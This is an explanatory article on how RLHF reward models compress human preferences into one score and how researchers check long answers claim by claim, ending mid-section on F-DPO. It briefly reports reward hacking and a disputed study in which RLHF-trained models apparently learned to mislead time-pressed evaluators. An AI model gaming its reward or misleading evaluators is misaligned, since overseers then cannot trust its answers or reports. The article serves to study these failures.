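# Single-score reward models and factual accuracy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

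## How does RLHF turn human judgments into a single score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method, which became famous with ChatGPT, suits goals that nobody can write as a rule, such as a helpful tone or the right amount of detail. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first teach a model the question-and-answer format from examples, then use RLHF largely for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. They now also use a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

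Factual accuracy is hard to capture in a single score. An answer can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, but the reward model returns one number for the whole text. The sections below explain where that number comes from and how researchers check an answer's statements one at a time.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. In RLHF, the policy is a language model that writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can already follow instructions when RLHF begins. Developers give it prompts and sample several answers to each. Human annotators then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) mentions clarity, relevance and accuracy as criteria an annotator might use, but the data include only which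 answer the annotator picked.

Annotators could also rate each answer, such as from one to five stars, or rank a longer list. Different people rate similar answers inconsistently, and Xiao and Zhu warn that this makes a model fitted to absolute scores worse, even though ratings seem more informative than choices between answers. Comparisons are easier for annotators and are among the simplest and most common forms of feedback in RLHF.

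A statistical model much older than language models turns the choices into scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to a later formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It has long served in sports analytics, and Zermelo's own term for the hidden quantity was "playing strengths". Each competitor has a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. In RLHF the competitors are answers to the same prompt. If r(A) is the score of answer A, and its strength is e raised to the power r(A), the model becomes:

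P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores does not change the probabilities. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not mean that an answer has three errors or is mostly true.

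The reward model is the model that supplies r. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and developers fit it to the annotators' choices by minimizing this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons by raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected answers until the gaps fit the choices as well as possible. The loss doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing. Someone who preferred answer A for a correct date and someone who preferred it for its layout contribute the same training example, although a reason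 that recurs across thousands of comparisons can still affect the scores.

The reward model is usually a language model itself, often a copy of the instruction-following model from the previous stage. For each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point, and ordinarily uses it to predict the next token. To build a reward model, developers add a small linear layer, known as a head, which produces a single score by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's hidden state. The last position can draw on everything before it, so its hidden state represents the prompt and the whole answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, calls this design a scalar reward model. Scalar rewards are the most common format because they are simple and can be used directly in reinforcement learning. The survey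 also lists sparsity and poor interpretability as their weaknesses.

### From the score to an update of the policy

Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes answers to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. Although it learned from pairs of answers, it now scores each answer alone, and only once, when the answer is complete. In the formulation of *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), the policy receives the reward when it chooses the token that ends the answer, and every earlier token has a reward of zero.

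Xiao and Zhu defend giving a single reward at the end of a text because its quality often becomes clear only once it is complete, and reinforcement learning can carry a final reward back to earlier steps. Deciding which tokens the reward should reinforce or suppress is called credit assignment, and the usual algorithms approach it using a quantity called the advantage.

The advantage is how much better an answer or token did than expected. Training makes tokens more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets the expected value from an additional model that learns to predict the coming reward at each token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, uses their average score as the expected value, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

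PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Developers usually penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before this stage. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy trained against it without limits will learn to raise the score in ways that do not improve the answers, a failure known as reward hacking. A full PPO system runs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the model that predicts rewards. GRPO does not use the last one.

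Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss also assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference model.

### Factuality and factual consistency

Whether an answer is accurate depends on what one checks it against. Factuality is agreement with the world, which in practice means agreement with evidence from an encyclopedia or a web search. Factual consistency is agreement with a particular source text, such as the article a model has to summarize. Papers also call this faithfulness or grounding.

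*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine would be both inconsistent with the article and false. However, a summary can have one of these faults without the other. If the article never mentions Merck, a summary adding that Merck makes the vaccine would be true but unsupported by the article. If the article had printed the wrong year, a summary that copied it would be consistent with the article but false.

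Researchers differ on how to treat statements in a summary that outside knowledge supports but the source document does not. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives them a separate label, "Out-Dependent". *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instead checks each claim against both the source document and web evidence, and counts support from either one as enough.

The difference also appears in test scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately. On questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%. On long answers that had to stay within a given document, o3 scored 36.2% and Claude scored 62.1%. A reward that improves one ability may not improve the other, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

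### Checking an answer claim by claim

To measure factuality in a long answer, most researchers now split it into claims, statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked alone. This work is modeled on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts," and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 34.7 facts. A whole sentence was too large a unit to judge, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

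The resulting score is factual precision:

factual precision = number of supported claims / number of claims

ChatGPT scored 58.3% on this measure, and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues state that the measure assumes every claim has equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong middle initial. It also assumes that support is relative to a chosen body of evidence, which must not contradict itself.

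Annotation cost four dollars per biography, and so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its successors follow the same sequence of steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims from the answer.
2. A search retrieves evidence for each claim.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

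SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also adds a step that rewrites vague claims to make sense out of context, and another that discards claims not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both FActScore and SAFE treat everything in a text as checkable, including jokes, advice and opinions. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it.

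An invented answer about Marie Curie illustrates the procedure: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. Her life is a lamp for every young scientist."

| Claim | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Warsaw | supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | 1867 | supported |
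| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | 1903 | supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. | 1911 | unsupported |

Three of the four claims have support, so factual precision is 0.75. A Bradley-Terry reward model would give the same answer a single score, and a reader couldn't tell from that score that 1921 is the unsupported part.

The score of 0.75 depends on how the text is divided into claims. If the extractor keeps Curie's place and year of birth together, as VeriScore's definition suggests, there are three claims and the score is 0.67. If it separates them and also counts the lamp as a claim, but finds no evidence for the lamp, the score is three out of five, or 0.6. Overlapping claims also distort the score. SAFE extracted four claims from one sentence about a museum, including "Longwood House is a place" and "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum",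 and the other two repeated much of the same content. Song and colleagues asked three people to compare claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore, and they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

Precision by itself also rewards saying little. If the answer about Curie consisted only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", it would score 1. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine precision with a form of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. With K at 6, the full answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, which gives 0.6. The one-sentence answer scores 0.29. Real systems show the same effect. In the results that *HalluLens* (2025) cites for LongFact,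 a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model, 92.8, but its F1 score with K at 64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, mostly because no search result settled some part of the claim. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore groups them with the inconclusive cases. A low score can therefore mean that an answer is wrong or only that the search found too little evidence. How far such verdicts can be trusted is a serious question for any training method that relies on them.

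Checking claims one by one is also slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that an average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so VeriScore needs 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. That is about 60 calls and takes 100 seconds, whereas a scalar reward model needs a single pass. They trained a small model to extract and verify all the claims at once. It ran 6.6 times as fast overall, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. Later papers still use the older pipeline. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric, and *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines.

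### Three senses of granularity

Critics of single-score rewards often ask for something more "fine-grained", but the term has at least three meanings in this literature. Min and colleagues use it for scoring small pieces of text. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* uses it for a richer set of labels for each sentence. Wu's survey uses "granularity" for the difference between judging a whole output and judging its intermediate steps, but also describes supervision from written critiques as "finer-grained" because they can express more than a number.

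The *unit of feedback* is the piece of text that receives its own score. It can be a whole answer, a sentence, a claim or a token. A *dimension* is one quality being judged, such as factuality, relevance or completeness. The *scale* is the set of values a score can take, such as yes or no, one to five stars, or any real number.

| Method | Unit | Dimensions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | whole answer | one, overall preference | continuous |
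| Star rating by an annotator | whole answer | one, overall quality | five steps |
| Verdicts in FActScore (Min and colleagues) | claim | one, factuality | yes or no |
| Image questions in FACTS (Cheng and colleagues) | whole answer | two, coverage and absence of contradictions | yes or no |

A method can be fine-grained in one respect and coarse in others. The standard reward model has the finest scale in the table, but it gives the whole response a single score, so a reader can't use it to find which date is wrong. FActScore has only two possible verdicts, supported or not supported, but it locates the error because it gives a verdict on each claim.

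Scoring dimensions separately can also reveal differences that are lost in a combined score. On the image questions, an answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and avoids contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%, a gap within the margin of error. However, Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 58.8%).

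Some methods change both the unit of feedback and the number of dimensions scored. Fine-Grained RLHF, for example, scores segments of an answer separately for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, so a gain over ordinary RLHF could come from the smaller unit or from the extra dimensions. The unit can also change between checking and training. If a pipeline verifies 23 claims one by one but then averages the verdicts into a single factual precision score to train the policy, the unit of feedback is the whole answer.

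## What does a Bradley-Terry score keep, and what does it lose?

A reward model condenses many qualities of an answer into one number. The simplest way to picture this is a weighted sum:

r = w · z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z lists the answer's qualities and w lists their weights. A real reward model's head computes such a sum from the numbers in the hidden state. There are 4,096 of these numbers in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 8,192 in one with 70 billion (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*). They have no labels such as "false claims" or "tone", so the example below invents two qualities that are easy to interpret. Each true claim adds 0.2 to the score, and each false claim subtracts 0.3.

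| Answer | True claims | False claims | Score | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5 | 0.80 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A beats B with probability sigmoid(0.3), or 0.57, while A and C tie. B ranks last even though it is the only answer without an error. Ranking by factual precision would put B first and C last.

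Every false claim lowers the score, since A would have 1.8 points without its error. But two true claims add 0.4, so adding one false claim along with two true ones raises the total by 0.1. More generally, extra text raises the score whenever more than 60% of its claims are true. PerplexityAI's biographies in FActScore had a precision of 71.5%, so every added paragraph of the same quality would have raised their score. An answer with 30 true claims and 15 false ones also scores 1.5, so the score alone doesn't distinguish it from A.

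### What comparisons identify

The weights in the example are given. In RLHF they have to come from annotators' choices, and Liu and colleagues show that fitting them amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between answers. A has three more true claims than B and one more false claim. If A wins 57% of a large number of comparisons with B, the weights must satisfy:

3 × w(true) + w(false) = 0.3

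The weights 0.2 and −0.3 satisfy this equation. So do 0.1 and 0, which ignore errors, and 0.05 and 0.15, which reward them. Further votes on A and B would estimate the 57% more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of these weights. Comparing A with C adds a second equation. C has three more true claims than A and two more false ones, and the two tie, so 3 × w(true) + 2 × w(false) = 0. Only 0.2 and −0.3 satisfy both equations.

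The same holds for thousands of features. Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down unknown quantities, and for one comparison it is:

I = p(1 − p) Δz Δzᵀ

Here Δz is the difference between the two answers' qualities and p is the probability that one beats the other. This matrix has rank one, so a comparison provides information about the weights only in the direction of Δz. If the outcome is nearly certain, it provides little even in that direction, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Fitting thousands of weights therefore requires thousands of pairs whose Δz point in different directions.

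In most real pairs, the two answers differ in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and recommended checking recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, but also longer, more cautious and more courteous. A reward model could fit this choice by giving weight to any of those qualities. Separating the qualities requires other pairs, such as a cautious wrong answer and a blunt correct one.

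Comparisons also don't set a zero point for the score. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward model could add five points to all answers about chemistry, take five from all answers about history, and fit the data equally well. A score of 1.5 on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better answer than a 1.2 on another, and the least bad of several wrong answers can have a high score. This is mostly harmless in training, since subtracting the group average in GRPO cancels any such constant. It matters more to a developer who wants to block answers below a fixed score as too inaccurate, because the comparisons provide no basis for choosing that threshold.

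### One choice, one bit

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A and B contain 16 claims between them, and a checker who labeled each one true or false would record up to 16 bits. If an annotator checked every claim but recorded only which answer they preferred, the dataset would still gain at most one bit.

The real figure is often lower. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calculated it for an older perception experiment in which the right answer was always known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed gap between the bars (which one was closer and by how much), but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap alone. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average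 for a tie and 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. Judging bars is much simpler than judging text, but preference data have the same weakness. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that binary labels discard information about the strength of a preference.

Repeated comparisons recover some of the information that a single comparison loses. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, an answer that wins 57 comparisons out of 100 leads by about 0.3 points, and one that wins 88 leads by about 2. The one-bit limit makes comparisons an inefficient way to learn about facts, but a reward model can still learn about them from a large dataset. How much it learns depends largely on how often an annotator's choice depends on a fact.

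With only two outcomes, a model can also easily make the right choice for the wrong reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied language models that write a critique of two answers before picking one. Judging by similarity to human critiques, roughly 20–30% of the correct picks came with a critique that was wrong or dwelt on minor points. On mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, correct results almost never came with invalid reasoning. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model judged both answers factually correct and picked the better organized one. The human critic preferred the same answer because the other contained historical inaccuracies.

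### Preferences that no set of scores can match

A prompt with n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and each pair can have its own win probability. A Bradley-Terry model describes all these probabilities with one score per answer. Only the differences between scores matter, so the model has n − 1 free parameters. With ten answers, that is nine parameters for 45 probabilities. Fang and colleagues describe this as trading expressive power for simplicity.

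When a Bradley-Terry model scores three answers, P, Q and R, any two of the pairwise win probabilities determine the third. If P beats Q 73% of the time and Q beats R 73% of the time, P scores one point higher than Q, and Q one point higher than R. P must then score two points higher than R and beat it 88% of the time. If annotators prefer P to R only 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates.

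The extreme case is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three annotators each care about one quality:

| Annotator's priority | Ranking |
|---|---|
| accuracy | P, Q, R |
| completeness | Q, R, P |
| brevity | R, P, Q |

Each of the three annotators ranks the answers consistently, but P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. Scores that matched these majorities would need r(P) > r(Q) > r(R) > r(P), which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, so it loses all three majorities.

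Xing states the general test using log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which in a Bradley-Terry model equal the difference between two scores. Score differences add up to zero around any cycle, so a set of scores exists only if the log odds around every cycle also add up to zero. In the example, each of the three steps has log odds of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the sum is 2.08, so no set of scores fits.

Xing then looked for cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models and excluded ties. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). After a correction for noise, describing the votes with one score per model lost about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence for cycles (p = 0.06). The analysis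 also compares whole models by pooling votes from different people and prompts, which can itself create cycles. A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, but even at face value the loss is small, so cycles are unlikely to be the main reason that reward models miss factual errors.

### What the fit recovers when annotators differ

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not its assumptions hold. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training converges on the closest Bradley-Terry model even if those assumptions fail. The closest model is the one with the smallest KL divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities, averaged over pairs by how often they appear in the data.

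They confirmed this on artificial data. When the preferences followed the formula, going from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the preferences broke the formula, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the scores were approaching their theoretical target. More comparisons of the same kind would not close the remaining gap, because it comes from the model's assumptions. Since common pairs dominate the average, a poor fit on a rare kind of pair adds little to it. Pairs in which a single wrong date decides which answer is better may be rare in this way.

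To isolate the weight on a false claim, researchers could take a correct answer, change one date and ask annotators to compare the two versions. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be unsuitable when one answer in a pair is an edited version of the other. Their proof guarantees that the model fits if the chosen and rejected answers are statistically independent given the prompt, which edited pairs are not. However, some dependent data also fit the model, so the warning justifies checking a dataset of edited pairs but not avoiding it.

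One common reason the formula fails is that the data combine judgments from annotators who use different criteria. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here is the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

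The Borda count depends on how often people prefer an answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company collects feedback on a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly pleases the majority and seriously harms the students who need it.

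Factual accuracy can lose out in the same way. Suppose annotators compare a polished answer that contains a false claim with a plainer, correct one. The 80% who judge by style value the polished answer one point more, while the 20% who check facts value the correct answer ten points more. On average, the correct answer is worth 1.2 points more (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But the polished answer wins 80% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts it 1.39 points ahead.

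A better formula would not solve this, because the fact-checkers would make the same choices if the correct answer were worth only a tenth of a point more to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such choices, even with unlimited data. They also show that the fitted ranking matches the average values if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every answer. An annotator's passing mood might work like that, but failing to check facts does not, because it helps only the answers that contain errors.

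The Borda count can also fail to pick an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out in its discussion of RLHF. This can happen even when annotators agree completely about what makes a good answer.

### When annotators overlook the difference

So far, the annotators have known what they were choosing between. An error that takes ten minutes to check may simply escape them. Xing models this by adding attention to the formula:

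log odds = default + attention × true difference

The "true difference" is how much better one answer would seem after full consideration. The default represents habits such as favoring a familiar format. If attention is zero and there is no default, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, however large the true difference.

Annotators can therefore split over a pair because the answers are about equally good, or because the difference between them is hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in score. A's 57% of the vote against B might mean that annotators weighed B's perfect accuracy and still slightly preferred A's extra facts, or that most of them never noticed A's error.

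Equal inattention to every pair would do little harm, because it would shrink all the gaps in proportion and preserve the ranking. Uneven attention can reverse it. Xing's example has three answers, here called D, E and F, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. To make it concrete, suppose that E and F are nearly the same text, so that an extra error in F stands out. D is organized differently, and comparing it with either of them takes careful reading. The annotators choose as follows:

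| Pair | True difference | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 1 | 60% |
| D and F | 2 | 60% |
| E and F | 1 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, yet when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks E above D. In that case, the fit gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which orders items by average win rate. D wins 60% of its comparisons on average, whereas E wins 40% against D and 88% against F, an average of 64%. E's average is higher because its advantage over F was easy to see.

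Inattention also raises the number of labels needed. Xing derives the minimum number needed to decide which of two answers is better with at most a 5% risk of error. If the better answer wins 60% of the time, the minimum is 20. If attention then drops to a tenth, the better answer wins 51% of the time and the minimum rises to about 2,000.

Even unlimited votes would not show whether a difference between two answers is small or often overlooked. Xing proves that for any ranking, some combination of defaults and attention levels would produce the observed choices. Training a larger reward model on the same kind of labels would not remove this ambiguity. Other measurements, such as how long annotators take, could help, and so could giving annotators evidence to check claims against. The formula for attention is an assumption, and the cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes are consistent with it but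 do not prove it. Experiments are needed to measure how often annotators miss false claims.

### Is the single number at fault?

None of these problems shows that a reward has to be more than one number. In reinforcement learning, the reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed that a goal can be expressed this way exactly when it ranks any two outcomes without cycles, meets two conditions on how it treats gambles between outcomes, and meets one condition on how it treats outcomes that unfold over time.

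*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the related position of Silver and colleagues, who argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, among other things. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that a fixed formula can combine several objectives, so having more than one is not in itself the obstacle. The difficult goals are those with a constraint, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget.

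Some goals for factual accuracy have that form. "Be as informative as possible, with no more than one false claim in a hundred on average" sets a limit across all answers. Whether one more risky answer is acceptable then depends on how close the others already are to that limit, which a fixed penalty per error can't express. But a rule that subtracts two points for every false claim is an ordinary sum. With that penalty in place of 0.3, the three answers from the beginning score −0.2 for A, 1.2 for B and −3.6 for C. The order now matches factual precision, and each answer still has one number on a continuous scale. A false claim now lowers the total unless at least ten true ones come with it.

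The heavier penalty has a drawback, which is that an empty answer scores zero and so beats A. Somebody has to decide how many true claims make up for one false one. Separate scores for accuracy and completeness would only postpone that decision, because an optimizer needs a single objective to rank changes that improve one quality and worsen another.

Using the penalty also requires a count of the false claims. In ordinary RLHF nobody counts them, and the most serious loss of information happens in the labels. If annotators overlook an error, or choose between answers for unrelated reasons, no reward model can recover the missing judgments about accuracy from their choices, whatever form its output takes. Only more informative labels can supply those judgments.

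Fitting the reward model's weights can lose further information. Even when annotators choose the more accurate answers, the fit may not separate accuracy from length or caution if those traits occur together in the pairs. The fit may also merge groups of annotators with different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of such a merger on a public dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. It also judged helpfulness less accurately than a model trained only on the helpfulness labels (68.2% against 72.6%).

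The single score also loses information. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained another reward model on the same pooled comparisons to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. When they ranked answers by the bottom of that range, the harmful answer won only 13.4% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The comparisons therefore contained signs of the conflict between the two standards, which the ordinary score averaged away.

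A single score also omits the location of an error, though the reward model may still be sensitive to it. With the original weights, deleting a true claim from A lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.3, and deleting the false one raises it to 1.8. Comparing the full answer's score with the scores after each of the ten deletions would therefore identify the false claim. With a real reward model, the differences would be harder to interpret because a deletion also changes the text's length and flow, and the test would work only if the model had learned to penalize false claims. Standard RLHF computes only the score for the full answer.

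## Do preference labels and reward models register false claims?

A reward model can learn to penalize false claims only if answers that contain them tend to lose comparisons. That depends on whether annotators notice the false claims and how much weight they give them. Several experiments have measured both.

### What annotators notice

The simplest test is to plant errors in one of two answers and see which answer people choose. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports this test on 100 LongFact prompts. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers changed one to three facts in one of them, such as a name, a number or a date. They tried to keep the style the same, and they corrected any obvious errors in the other answer. Three annotators then compared the two answers. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and picked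 the more accurate answer in 76.83% of the rest. Across all comparisons, they picked the more accurate answer about 63% of the time and the one with planted errors about 19% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 77% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of 1.2 points. Annotators therefore register false claims, at least when the answers are otherwise similar. In ordinary preference data, the answers also differ in length, tone and layout, and those differences can easily outweigh 1.2 points.

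*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compares how much factual errors and other kinds of error lower people's overall ratings of a text. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal to answer. A regression then estimated how far each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

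Some of that gap may come from the measurement. The regression used the crowdworkers' marks, not verified errors, and the crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Noisy marks make a kind of error look less important than it is. General impressions also affected the marks. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed the crowdworkers some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these responses for factual errors more often, even though they were no less true.

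In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive texts than for cautious ones. Compared with texts written without these instructions, the cautious texts had fewer factual errors by the researchers' count but more by the crowdworkers' count. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks may be biased. Still, the result matches the uneven attention in Xing's model, in which errors that are harder to see lower an answer's score less.

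Assertive texts also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused the other. Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in the study trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary, since the models also differed in other ways.

Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. The evaluators saw the question, two possible answers, and a language model's choice with an argument for it. The experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgments of this task and one on Chatbot Arena votes. Before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong in 41–43% of cases and accepted 41–47%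 of the model's wrong answers. After RLHF, they were wrong in 58.5% of cases with the first reward model and 48.2% with the second, and they accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers. The model's accuracy barely changed.

The increase after RLHF is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and attributed much of the finding to major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Their objection concerns the RLHF stage, so it does not affect the error rates from before that stage. Those rates are already high, given that a coin toss would be wrong half the time.

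Annotators could supply more information by marking where an error is, but this is difficult too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers judged only 45.3% of 108 annotations correct, though the crowdworkers who made them had passed a qualification task. The study covered propaganda techniques as well as errors in generated text, so the figure isn't specific to factual errors.

### Correcting labels that favor false answers

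If annotators sometimes prefer the false answer, developers can check the pairs and reverse those labels. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, did this in F-DPO, a variant of DPO. They started with about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork preference data, labeled by both people and models. GPT-4o mini then labeled each answer as factual or hallucinated. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one factual error or unsupported claim, was vague, or omitted a critical fact. The researchers also added answers with two or three planted errors. They swapped the two answers in a pair wherever the preferred one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual.

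The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them the chosen answer was factual and the rejected one was hallucinated. F-DPO gives these pairs extra weight through a change to the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β(m − λΔh))

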